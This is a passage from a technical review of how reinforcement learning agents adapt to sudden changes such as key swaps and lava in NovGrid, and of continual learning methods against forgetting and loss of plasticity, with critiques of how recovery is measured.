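| Harmless lava becomes deadly (LavaNotSafe) | 2.56 (60%) | 0.96 (80%) | 0.90 (20%) | 3.65 (30%) |
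| Deadly lava replaces safe walls (CrossingBarrier) | 0.65 (100%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.41 (100%) | 0.54 (100%) |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless (LavaProof) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.08 (71%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.06 (100%) |
| The robot's thighs double in length (ThighIncrease) | 3.40 (100%) | 1.69 (100%) | 4.32 (100%) | 1.66 (100%) |

Balloch concludes that randomness and deliberate variety help most consistently. Randomness suits the walking robot because a slightly different push at each joint may already work with the longer legs, so noise alone can lead the agent towards the new solution. In the grid, a small variation on fetching the yellow key won't fetch the blue one. RE3's bonus for variety did help there, but it was slower than plain PPO on the robot.

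Methods that reward curiosity about the agent's own influence did worse. For example, ICM, which rewards the agent when it fails to predict the results of its actions, averaged 7.58 million steps when the lava became deadly. Balloch suggests that such agents overlook changes they didn't cause. That explanation doesn't fit these grids well, because a changed lock or a newly dangerous patch of lava has no effect on the agent until it acts on it.

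*Is Exploration All You Need?* also reports that in grid worlds, agents that learned the original task more slowly adapted faster. The averages in Balloch's thesis barely show this pattern for the key swap. Across the eleven agents, the correlation between the time to learn the original task and the time to adapt is only about −0.15, and RE3 was among the fastest at both.

### What the averages leave out

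RE3's average of 0.90 million steps on LavaNotSafe is the best in its row, but only 20% of its runs recovered. With ten runs per method, that average comes from two runs at most. Plain PPO looks almost three times as slow, but three times as many of its runs recovered.

The ranking depends on how many steps a failed run counts as. If each counts as 5 million, RE3 averages 4.2 million steps, plain PPO 3.5 million and NoisyNets 1.8 million. Balloch lists 5 million as the number of steps after this change, although some of his averages, such as ICM's, exceed it. RE3 falls behind plain PPO if a failed run counts as more than about 3.4 million steps. Tr-AUC, which does include runs that failed to recover, ranks the three in the same order: 0.84 for NoisyNets, 0.74 for PPO and 0.68 for RE3.

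NoisyNets still recovers faster than PPO from the key swap under this check. One run in nine didn't recover, but counting it as 3 million steps, the length of the trial after the swap, raises the average only to about 1.19 million. That is well below PPO's 1.50 million, though no longer clearly better than RE3's 1.21 million.

The figures for LavaProof have a different problem. Six of the eleven agents have exactly the same figure, 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. That is about two updates (20,480 steps), because the agents collected 2,048 steps in each of five parallel copies of the grid before every update. The performance of these six agents probably never dropped, because the old route around the lava still worked, so they met the 95% requirement without learning anything. It is very unlikely that all six discovered a shortcut, in every run, by their second update.

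On an 8×8 grid, an agent that reaches the goal in t steps earns 1 − t/640, so the old 18-step route earns 0.972 and a 6-step shortcut earns 0.991. The shortcut is a third as long but earns only 2% more. An agent can therefore exceed 95% of the shortcut's reward, which is 0.941, while still taking the old route.

Balloch's account of the runs supports this. He reports that ICM and another method, GIRL, didn't consistently take the shortcut, yet they share the best score. DIAYN, which he singles out for doing well on this change, took nearly three times as long by the same measure. When the change opens a shortcut, a tester should measure the number of steps to the goal or the share of episodes in which the agent crosses the lava.

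### Continuing or starting again

Restarting looks like the worst response because it discards everything the agent knows about walls, doors and movement. Balloch's experiment had no group that restarted, but two of its changes reverse each other: LavaNotSafe ends with the deadly-lava maze, and LavaProof begins with it. The time untrained agents took to learn that maze at the start of LavaProof is therefore roughly the time an agent would need if it restarted after LavaNotSafe. The same reasoning works in the other direction. It also works for the key swap, since a grid with a working blue key should be about as hard to learn as one with a working yellow key.

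| Change | PPO, starting from nothing | PPO, continuing | NoisyNets, starting from nothing | NoisyNets, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow | 2.56 million steps | 1.50 million | 2.45 million | 0.97 million |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 1.70 million | 2.56 million | 1.31 million | 0.96 million |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 0.07 million | Unclear | 0.10 million | Unclear |

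After the key swap, PPO needed about 40% fewer steps to recover when it continued training than when it restarted from scratch. When the lava became deadly, continuing took PPO longer than restarting, even excluding the 40% of runs that never recovered. An agent that has learned to cross lava keeps walking into it, and each time the episode ends before the agent can learn the long way round. NoisyNets did better by continuing, perhaps because its noise made it stop walking into the lava sooner. Results varied a lot between runs, so the lava result is a reason to include a restarted agent in future tests, but it doesn't prove that restarting is better.

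When the lava became harmless, a new agent would probably have found the short route within about 70,000 steps, while a trained agent might have kept taking the long one indefinitely. Starting over is little help in practice, though, because there is no reason to restart an agent whose reward hasn't dropped.

In *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020) directly compared adjusting a network with starting from scratch after an agent gains or loses an input, such as when a robot's rear camera breaks. NovGrid excludes this kind of change. A network built for one set of inputs can't accept another, so the usual remedy is to build a new one and start again. They trained a learner to imitate a known ideal behaviour from 1,000 examples, stopped, added or removed an input, adjusted the network and resumed training. The adjusted learner did better than one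 that started from scratch.

Their test was supervised, however, so the learner received the correct output for every example whatever it did. A habit could slow its learning but couldn't stop it from seeing the right data. In the lava maze, PPO's habit did stop it from seeing the right data, so their result doesn't settle the question for agents that collect their own experience.

A middle course is to reset some of the network's weights from time to time. Balloch reviews research which found that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, and that early experience has a lasting influence on them. Partial resets can restore the ability to learn. Agents that store past experience can then retrain on it quickly, but after a sudden change it still includes thousands of cases in which the yellow key worked. An agent that resets its network but keeps all its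 old data may learn the same mistake again.

### How WorldCloner repairs its rules

The methods so far store all of an agent's knowledge together in network weights. The key swap changes one fact, so an agent that stored its facts separately could replace that one and keep the rest. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) built an agent called WorldCloner on this principle. It uses a neural network trained with PPO to choose actions and a separate set of written rules to predict what each action will do.

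Each rule has a condition on the state, an action and an effect. One rule might apply when the agent stands in front of a locked door with the yellow key. The action is to unlock, and the effect is that the door is no longer locked. The condition gives a range for each numerical feature, such as the agent's row and column, and a set of allowed values for features such as colour. After every action, WorldCloner compares what happened with its rules, and one of four things follows:

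1. If a rule covers the situation and predicts the right effect, the rules stay as they are.
2. If no rule fits, WorldCloner writes a new one that covers only this exact state.
3. If a rule has the right action and effect but its range is too narrow, WorldCloner widens the range. A rule about stepping forward that covers columns 1 to 3 grows to cover column 4 once the agent has stepped forward there.
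4. If a rule covers the situation but predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits its range to leave this state out and writes a new rule for it. This happens when the agent first tries to step forward into a wall.

In an empty grid, WorldCloner's rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps. Once the agent has learned its task, WorldCloner switches off learning and only checks its predictions. It switches learning back on when a rule fails twice in a row, so two consecutive jams would also restart learning.

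After the key swap, the agent fetches the yellow key as usual and tries the door, which stays locked. This contradicts the old rule. The rule applied only to this situation, so splitting its range leaves nothing to keep. WorldCloner therefore deletes the rule and records that unlocking the door with the yellow key has no effect.

WorldCloner then uses the corrected rules to simulate sequences of actions, and adds this imagined practice to the data that train the network. In these simulations the agent repeatedly reaches the door with the yellow key and fails to open it, so its network comes to value that position less and the agent begins to act more randomly. Imagined practice can't lead it to the solution yet, because it has no rule for opening anything with the blue key. The agent has to try that in the real grid. One success is enough to create the rule, and the agent can then rehearse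 the whole new route in simulation.

The designers used 60% real experience and 40% imagined. With a larger share of imagined experience, the agent didn't recover fully.

### WorldCloner's mixed results

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, an agent that learns a neural network model of its environment and trains its policy entirely inside that model. PPO and DreamerV2 kept learning throughout because neither could detect a change. The table shows how many steps each agent took in the real grid to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

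| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never found the shortcut | 83,000 |

WorldCloner outperformed PPO after every change. DreamerV2 adapted almost twice as fast as WorldCloner after the key swap and about as fast when the lava became deadly, but it had not learned to take the shortcut across now-harmless lava even after 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent never stepped on it in imagined rollouts and never learned to do so in the grid. As a result, it never collected the data that would have corrected the model.

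DreamerV2 was fast in the grid but needed far more computation than WorldCloner. After the key swap, it made 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million. The researchers therefore count updates as a separate measure. DreamerV2 would be better for an underwater vehicle with plenty of computing power, since each real attempt is expensive, while WorldCloner would be better for a small device that can try things cheaply.

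Some of WorldCloner's advantage over PPO comes from replacing real experience with imagined experience. When the lava became harmless, WorldCloner needed 83,000 real steps, but its real and imagined experience together came to 138,000 updates, almost the same as PPO's 139,000. Each imagined step therefore replaced about one real step. After the key swap, WorldCloner needed fewer updates than PPO even with imagined experience included, 1.63 million against 2.25 million, so the imagined practice there seems to have been more useful than an equal amount of real experience.

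The shortcut row has the same weakness as the thesis's LavaProof scores. DreamerV2 already earned 0.965 before the change, which is 97% of the 0.991 that PPO and WorldCloner eventually reached. It would have passed the 95% rule immediately, and the researchers recorded a failure only because they also checked whether it took the shortcut. They don't explain how PPO and WorldCloner, which both earned 0.972 before the change, could need tens of thousands of steps to reach the same threshold.

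Three runs is a small sample for results this variable. In some runs after the two harder changes, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found the new solution very early but then couldn't use it consistently. WorldCloner's rule learner also receives a ready-made list of facts, such as each object's type, colour and position and whether the door is locked. A robot with a camera would first have to extract those facts from images, and its mistakes would end up in the rules.

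These results also show that recovery times from different experiments can't be compared directly. PPO took about 300,000 steps to recover from a key swap in the NovGrid paper, 1.5 million in Balloch's thesis and 2.25 million here. The first experiment used a smaller grid, and the networks and settings also differed. Showing that a new agent recovers faster than PPO therefore requires running PPO again on the same grid.

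Balloch's thesis also tackles the weakness behind DreamerV2's failure. He compares it to a commuter who knows only the usual route and so has no mental map to consult when a road closes. A model of the environment needs broad experience, while a policy needs experience near the best route, but Dreamer agents draw training data for both without accounting for this difference. His method, dual-objective priority sampling, selects data to suit each one while keeping the two sets similar enough for the model and policy to work together. He reports that agents using it adapt better than the standard Dreamer. The method can't help, though, if the agent has never collected any data on the shortcut.

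### Planning with the corrected model

WorldCloner can correct its rule after one or two failed attempts, but its network takes 980,000 steps to adapt. Once WorldCloner has a rule that the blue key opens the door, a planner could in principle find the new route without further practice, by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent takes a similar approach. It has no trained policy to update. For each legal move, it estimates the value of the resulting position as the sum of four amounts: the value of its properties, the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns, the same balance over five laps of the board, and the potential income from completing a colour set. It rules out any move that risks bankruptcy, then picks the remaining move with the highest estimate. It looks only one move ahead because dice, cards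 and opponents create too many possible futures to search, and games in the evaluation were limited to three hours each.

If the rent on a property doubles, the agent uses the new rent in its next decision. It learns the odds of the dice more gradually, by combining its initial expectation with the rolls it has seen. If one number starts to come up too often, each roll slightly changes the estimated odds, which changes the estimated chances of landing on each property.

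The agent can only correct quantities that its designers included in the formula, such as rents. The formula has no term for an object they didn't anticipate. This may be why the agent won so few games after hard changes that introduced new kinds of objects or actions, though the evaluators kept the exact changes secret.

Hybrid agents try to fill this gap by planning with what they know and learning only what is missing. RAPid-Learn, which Shivam Goel and colleagues presented in 2022, starts with a symbolic plan, such as fetching the yellow key, opening the door and walking to the goal. When a step fails and replanning doesn't help, the agent sets up a small reinforcement learning problem in which it only has to reach a state from which the planner can finish the task. In the grid, that would be any state with the door open.

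The hybrid's search is much shorter because it gets its reward as soon as the door opens, whereas a PPO agent gets none until it has also reached the goal. The hybrid can then store what it learned as a new way to carry out the "open door" step and keep the rest of its plan. However, somebody has to supply the symbols and the initial rules. A hybrid of this kind also starts learning only when a step fails, so it would miss shortcuts.

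### Adjusting without new training

A system responds fastest to a change it has been prepared for. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots published by Ashish Kumar and colleagues in 2021, trains a walking policy in simulation under many combinations of hidden conditions, such as ground friction, load weight and motor strength.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator provides the hidden conditions, a network compresses them into a short list of numbers, and the policy learns to walk with those numbers as an extra input. A real robot can't access the ground's friction directly, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate the same numbers from the robot's recent movements and commands. If a command moves a leg differently than usual, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts its gait. The adjustment takes a fraction of a second because no weights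 have to change.

A similar agent for the grid would train on thousands of grids that differ in a hidden condition, whether the yellow or the blue key works. After the swap, one or two failures would change the agent's estimate of which key works, and it would fetch the blue key immediately instead of after a million steps. If the locks in training also jammed sometimes, the agent could learn how many failures to wait for before switching keys, which amounts to learning the Bayesian calculation for jams and changes from examples. The in-context agents that Run and Ding surveyed adapt in a similar way.

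The method works only for conditions like those in training. An agent that has practised with yellow and blue keys may have no useful response to a door that needs two keys at once. The key swap is also not a novelty for this agent, which has already met both kinds of lock. Comparing its recovery time with that of a PPO agent trained only with a yellow key would mostly measure the difference in their training. A fair comparison would give both agents the same varied training or test them on a change neither has met.

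Agents that infer hidden conditions also make resilience harder to measure. Resilience is supposed to show how an agent performs without adapting, so testers usually freeze the agent's weights. But these agents adapt even with frozen weights, so their resilience scores would include their recovery. To measure the initial drop separately, the tester would also have to clear the agent's memory before each attempt at the door, or score only the first attempt after the swap.

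## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

An agent can recover fully from the key swap and still fail at half the doors in a building that has both the old and new kinds. The recovery measures would miss this failure because, after the change, they cover only the changed environment. A continual learner must also still be able to do its earlier tasks.

### Scoring every task after every stage

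Suppose agents A and B both learn to open 95% of yellow-key doors and then train on blue-key doors. Afterwards, A opens 95% of blue-key doors but only 10% of yellow-key doors. B opens 70% of blue-key doors and 90% of yellow-key doors.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) records such results in a matrix R, where R_{i,j} is the score on task j after the agent finishes training on task i.

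| Agent has just finished training on | A, yellow-key doors | A, blue-key doors | B, yellow-key doors | B, blue-key doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-key doors | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Blue-key doors | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The blank cells would hold the scores on blue-key doors before any practice with them, which matter for forward transfer. Backward transfer measures how later training affects earlier tasks. For T tasks, it is

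BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}), summed over i from 1 to T − 1

Each term is the final score on a task minus the score just after the agent learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. With two tasks there is only one term, so A's backward transfer is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85 and B's is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. A scores higher on a test of adaptation, which counts only the blue-key doors, and B scores higher on a test of retention.

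B has the higher average final score, 0.80 against 0.525, but that average gives both kinds of door equal weight. If more than about 76% of the doors take the blue key, A opens more doors overall.

Backward transfer is also easy to misread. An agent that never learns to use the blue key forgets nothing and scores 0, better than A or B. With many tasks, a complete failure on one may barely change the average. An agent that learns 20 tasks and forgets only one of the first 19, as badly as A did, scores −0.045, slightly better than B. A tester should therefore publish the whole matrix.

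Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more than once per task, which adds rows to the matrix. The column for blue-key doors then becomes a recovery curve, so the same matrix can show both how fast the agent adapts and how much it forgets.

### How training on new data erases old skills

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the current data. While the agent trains on blue-key doors, that error doesn't include mistakes at yellow-key doors. But the agent uses the same weights for both kinds of door. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training changes weights the old task depends on to suit the new one.

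Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed that the order of the data can cause this damage even when the network is large enough for every task. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The network reached an average accuracy of 0.83 when they shuffled all the tasks together, but only 0.53 when it learned them one after another.

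More practice made the forgetting worse. With five passes through each task instead of one, accuracy on the shuffled data rose to 0.89, but accuracy after learning the tasks in sequence fell to 0.43. Backward transfer dropped from −0.08 to −0.40. Similarly, an agent that keeps practising with the blue key after mastering it may lose more of its skill with the yellow one.

Erden, Gasmi and Faltings (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition*, prefer the term "destructive adaptation" to "catastrophic forgetting" because new learning overwrites old knowledge. The term also fits agent A, because the same updates that trained it to use the blue key removed its ability to use the yellow one.

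### Replay, weight protection and separate networks

Replay stores some old examples and reuses them in later training. An agent with unlimited memory and computing time could store everything and retrain before each decision, as Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort point out in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (2022). Real agents have to choose what to store, and the amount stored grows with the number of tasks.

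Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory or GEM, uses stored examples to check each update. It computes the gradient g for the current data and a gradient g_k for the stored examples of each earlier task k. If

⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

then a small update along g should not increase the error on any earlier task, and GEM goes ahead with it. (The brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when two vectors point in broadly opposite directions.) If the condition fails for some task, GEM replaces g with the nearest vector that satisfies it for all of them. On the rotated digits, GEM reached an accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of +0.05, so learning new angles slightly improved its performance on old ones.

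Weight protection needs no stored examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_{A,i} is its value at the end of task A. F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much performance on task A depends on weight i. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

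The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on important weights. Suppose a weight θ is 0 after task A, and task B's error is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. With the penalty added, the total is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λF). If λF is 9, the weight moves only to 0.1, but if λF is 0.1, it moves to 0.91. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' tests, a penalty that was equally strong for every weight left the network too little freedom to learn the new task properly.

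They also tried EWC on sets of ten Atari games, giving one point for each game on which the agent reached human level. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it never learned to play more than one at a time, so its total stayed below 1. The agent also had a system for identifying which game was on the screen, and a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the image experiments in a paper with the same title, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found a smaller benefit on their rotated digits. After one pass through each task, accuracy was 0.55 with EWC and 0.53 without it. After five passes, it was 0.61 with EWC and 0.43 without it.

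Another solution is to give each task its own network, so that training on one can't disturb another. The difficulty then is choosing the right network. Erden and colleagues pair each policy network with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. At the start of each episode, their agent runs its observations through every autoencoder and proceeds as follows:

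1. If at least one reconstruction error is below that autoencoder's threshold, the agent uses the policy paired with the smallest error.
2. If every error is above its threshold, the agent treats the environment as new and trains another policy and autoencoder.

They tested their agent on three MiniGrid tasks, including one with a door and a key, and on three Atari games. They report that an ordinary agent lost its earlier skills completely, while theirs kept them without being told when the task had changed. The drawback is that their agent learns each new environment with a fresh network, even when its existing skills cover most of what that environment requires.

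Sharing skills between tasks can avoid some of this repetition. The robot-control agent in *SPIRE* (2026) learned one task, then three others, and then returned to the first. It met the researchers' retention criteria in all 24 runs, and its performance on the first task never ended more than 8.08% below its earlier level. It also learned the last new task faster than an agent without the earlier training.

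### Keeping two rules that conflict

Even if the agent keeps what it learned about the yellow key, it still needs to know when to use that key. Suppose all the doors look alike, and the agent can take only one key to each. If it takes the yellow key with probability p, it opens at most a share p of the yellow-key doors and 1 − p of the blue-key doors. The two scores therefore can't add up to more than 1, however well the network's weights are protected. B's scores add up to 1.60, so B must have further information or a second try. A's scores also exceed the limit, adding up to 1.05.

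Without that information, GEM can fail to adapt. Suppose a yellow-key door and a blue-key door give the network exactly the same input, and the agent chooses between fetching the yellow key and fetching the blue one. The stored example pushes the network towards yellow and the current one pushes it towards blue, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. GEM applies the update closest to the current gradient that doesn't harm the old task, which in this case is no update. The agent would keep fetching the yellow key indefinitely, even though the door now needs the blue one. EWC could also slow recovery, since it protects the weights that favour the yellow key.

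An agent can keep both rules in three ways:

- It can use a cue, such as a coloured frame around the door or a sign at the entrance to each wing. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato give their network a task descriptor, an extra input that identifies the task, because the same input can require different answers in different tasks.
- It can remember which rule holds now. This works if one rule lasts for a while, as when every lock in the building takes the same key until someone changes them all. It fails if each door's key is independent of the last door's.
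- It can try both keys. This always works if the doors allow a second attempt, but the agent sometimes has to make an extra trip.

Most continual learning benchmarks don't test whether an agent can replace an answer that has become wrong. They use what Bagus and colleagues call the default scenario, in which each new task brings new classes of data and the correct answer for an old example never changes. A network that learns cats and dogs, then ships and trucks, doesn't have to unlearn anything. High retention in such a benchmark is therefore little evidence of how an agent would handle a lock that has changed.

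A cue can also make a test too easy. Bagus and colleagues note that some researchers tell the network during testing which task each example belongs to. If each task contains only one class, this gives away the answer. Telling the agent at the door "this is a blue-key door" would also give away the answer.

### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, however well it remembers the past. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and was tested only on that pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. The tasks also didn't get harder on average.

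The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a much simpler linear network. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports a drop in accuracy from 89% to 77%.

In another experiment, an agent using PPO, the same algorithm as the NovGrid baseline, controlled a simulated four-legged ant while the friction of the floor changed abruptly every 2 million steps. The agent did well until the first change, then worse and worse. PPO also collapsed when Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant, so long training was enough to cause the failure. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A tester who introduces a single change after a short training period might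 never see this failure, but an agent that had worked for months could already be unable to learn when it met its first change.

Most units in the failing networks had become dormant, rarely producing any output, and the weights kept growing. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random starting values at each step. This kept the network able to learn on the image tasks. A penalty on large weights also helped, while some popular training techniques, including dropout, made the problem worse. Researchers still debate the causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that offer several explanations, including the curvature of the error function and a collapse in the network's spectrum.

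Loss of plasticity may affect results like those in Balloch's lava experiment, where PPO took longer to learn the deadly-lava maze when it continued training than when it started again. The agent's habit of walking into the lava could explain the delay, but so could a reduced ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues note that these explanations are hard to separate in reinforcement learning because the agent's behaviour determines its data. A tester could train the old network and a new one on the same recordings of an agent that already knows the long way round. If the old network still learned more slowly, habit alone couldn't explain the difference.

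Remedies for forgetting and for loss of plasticity can work against each other. Protecting weights preserves old skills but leaves less room for new ones, and resetting units does the reverse. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the need to balance new learning against retention is often called the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a related trade-off in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. They built Banyan, a grid world in which the agent moves, combines and transforms objects to make a target object. They varied the number of floor plans, objects and recipes in each stage of training. When they changed the tasks once, agents that had trained on more variety in the first stage had a smaller drop in success at the start of the second. A greater variety of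 recipes also improved backward transfer.

Over a sequence of ten stages, a little variety helped agents learn later tasks, but with a lot of variety their success on new tasks levelled off. Their success on old tasks kept improving, even though they no longer practised them. Such an agent would score highly on backward transfer while it was becoming worse at adapting. Most of the ten-stage experiments used only three runs per setting, though the researchers found the same pattern with other learning algorithms, with larger networks and in a physics-based environment.

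Banyan's tasks don't contradict each other. The rules for combining objects never change, and the agent receives a description of the object it has to make. Both facts should make it easier for new training to improve old skills than it would be with two incompatible keys.

### Whether continual learning includes adaptation

Balloch and colleagues say that adaptation to novelty differs from continual learning partly because continual learners usually know when one task ends and the next begins. This was a fair description of common practice in 2022. A review by Bagus and colleagues from that year found that most work on continual reinforcement learning treated the task boundaries as given.

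As a definition, the claim doesn't hold. Bagus and colleagues rank continual learning methods by how much they are told:

| Level | What the learner is told |
|---|---|
| 0 | Which task each example belongs to, in training and testing |
| 1 | Which task each example belongs to, in training only |
| 2 | Only partial information in training, such as when the task changes |
| 3 | Nothing about tasks |

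Level 3 methods are task-agnostic, also called "task-free" when the learner gets no notice of task boundaries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent already inferred which game it was playing, and giving it the correct label improved its score only modestly. But the games look different, which is a strong cue, and working without labels is easier than detecting a change the agent can't see. Erden and colleagues assume that a new task comes with a visible change, so their autoencoders would detect nothing unusual after the key swap and would select the yellow-key policy. They say their method is straightforward to extend to invisible changes in reward, but the swap changes the lock, not the reward for reaching the goal.

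*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the field without requiring agents to remember earlier tasks. The definition starts with a basis, which is a set of fixed ways of acting, such as all the policies that a particular network can represent. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience, and an agent stops learning if it settles on one member for good. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never settle on one.

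Their example is a grid world that contains several hidden MDPs. At each step, the world has a 0.001 probability of switching to another MDP, with different walls and rewards, without notice to the agent. In a test with ten such MDPs, a version of a standard algorithm that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward than a version whose learning rate fell to zero.

By this definition, a door that keeps changing its key without notice is a continual learning problem. An agent succeeds at it mainly by adapting, and remembering the old rule helps only because that rule may return. If the door changes its key only once, the problem isn't continual, because an agent can switch to the blue key and keep using it without lowering its long-run average reward.

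The result also depends on the basis. If every policy in it only fetches one colour of key, an agent has to keep switching between policies. But the basis might include a policy with memory, such as "use the last key that worked, and try the other after a failure". If no other policy does better, an agent can settle on this one, and the same door is no longer a continual problem. Abel and colleagues accept this, but argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers have limited computing power and particular learning rules. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, makes a similar point about changing the learning rule.

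Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, instead treat continual learning as one step in responding to novelty. Their example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When the robot meets a stranger, it detects that the person is new, infers that they are probably a guest, and asks their name. It then takes pictures and learns to recognise the guest without forgetting the others. The robot starts this process itself, without an engineer retraining it.

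The proposal is a framework, and its hotel example leaves out the hardest part of the key swap. The robot can learn to recognise David and still be right about John, whereas an agent that learns about the blue key must also correct its old belief about the lock. Liu and colleagues set such changes aside because they think a system able to learn new classes should handle them relatively easily. GEM's deadlock at the identical doors suggests that these changes can be hard, since a method designed to preserve old answers can prevent the agent from correcting one. *Continual Novelty Detection* (2022) reports that continual learning changes how novelty detectors behave, which is a further difficulty for a system that combines the two.

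Continual learning requires agents to adapt to each new task, but it scores them differently than adaptation research does.

### When old knowledge slows adaptation

Old skills can interfere with new learning even when a model retains them perfectly. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) points out that negative transfer in continual learning includes both this interference and the loss of old knowledge to new learning. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the interference in reinforcement learning, where skills from earlier tasks can mislead an agent when a new environment is very different. Its method uses a statistical test at the start of each task to decide whether the agent should begin with its stored knowledge.

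*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines such interference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which each new level can change the layout, the objects and the condition for winning. The agent was a language model with fixed weights that stored what it learned in scripts and notes. A separate log recorded every action and observation. Because the agent's memory was in files, the researchers could read what it kept after each level instead of inferring this from its score.

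Across seven runs with three different models, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level, and only 33 of 630 references between scripts linked scripts from different levels. More often, it wrote a new script that kept the general rules and dropped the details of the old level. In one game, it carried over five functions that described the rules and replaced four that described the layout and the winning condition. Because the log preserved everything, the agent could discard a script and later reconstruct what it needed.

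The notes worked less well because the agent never removed claims that had become false, so it had to check the log to resolve contradictions. The most serious error, which Wu and colleagues found in three runs of one game, was hard-coding a value in a script when that value was correct on one level but wrong on the next. This slowed the agent down because it kept using what it accurately remembered from the old level, not because it had forgotten anything.

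The successful repair replaced the fixed value with a parameter that the agent had to set again for each level. In the door example, the rule "fetch the yellow key" would become "fetch the key that opens this door", with the colour left blank until the agent has checked it. The rest of the routine could then stay the same however many times the colour changed.

These runs tested adaptation more than retention. The agent never returned to a level it had completed, so Wu and colleagues couldn't measure backward transfer. The runs also differed in their models, prompts and settings, so we can't tell which of these caused the differences in memory. Although nobody announced the new levels, the score rose each time the agent completed one, so the agent had a signal for when to question its old assumptions. An agent whose lock changes overnight wouldn't have that signal.

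## Using knowledge from one environment in another

Researchers in domain adaptation and transfer learning study when knowledge from a source environment helps or harms an agent in a target environment. This depends largely on whether the target looks different from the source or works differently.

### Domains and tasks

In his thesis, Balloch starts from the usual definitions in transfer learning, which split a learning problem in two:

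- a domain is D = {X, P(X)}, the set of possible inputs together with how often each occurs;
- a task is T = {Y, P(Y|X)}, the set of possible outputs together with the probability of each output given the input.

Suppose each input is a picture of the grid with one key in view, and the output is whether that key opens the door. Repainting the walls changes only P(X), the distribution of inputs, which is called covariate shift or virtual drift. The key swap changes only P(Y|X), which is called real drift. The agent sees the same pictures as often as before, but the right answer to each one has flipped. Some guarantees in domain adaptation apply only to covariate shift. For instance, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a result that assumes P(Y|X) is equal in both domains.

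Balloch adapts the definitions to MDPs. The domain becomes {S, A, P}, and the task becomes {R, Π*}, where Π* is the set of optimal solutions. This version no longer separates how things look from what follows from them, because P, which describes the results of actions, is now part of the domain.

| Change | Inputs, P(X) | What follows, P(Y\|X) | Domain in an MDP | Task in an MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
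| New paint on the walls | Changes | Same | Changes, if the state records wall colour | Same |
| The blue key replaces the yellow | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The reward moves to another square | Same | Changes, if Y is the best action | Same | Changes |

In an MDP, any change in P that affects the best solution also changes the task, so calling it a "domain change" gives little information about what an agent has to relearn. It is more useful to separate the inputs from what follows them, a distinction that also underlies the best-known theorem in the field.

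### A limit on the error in a new domain

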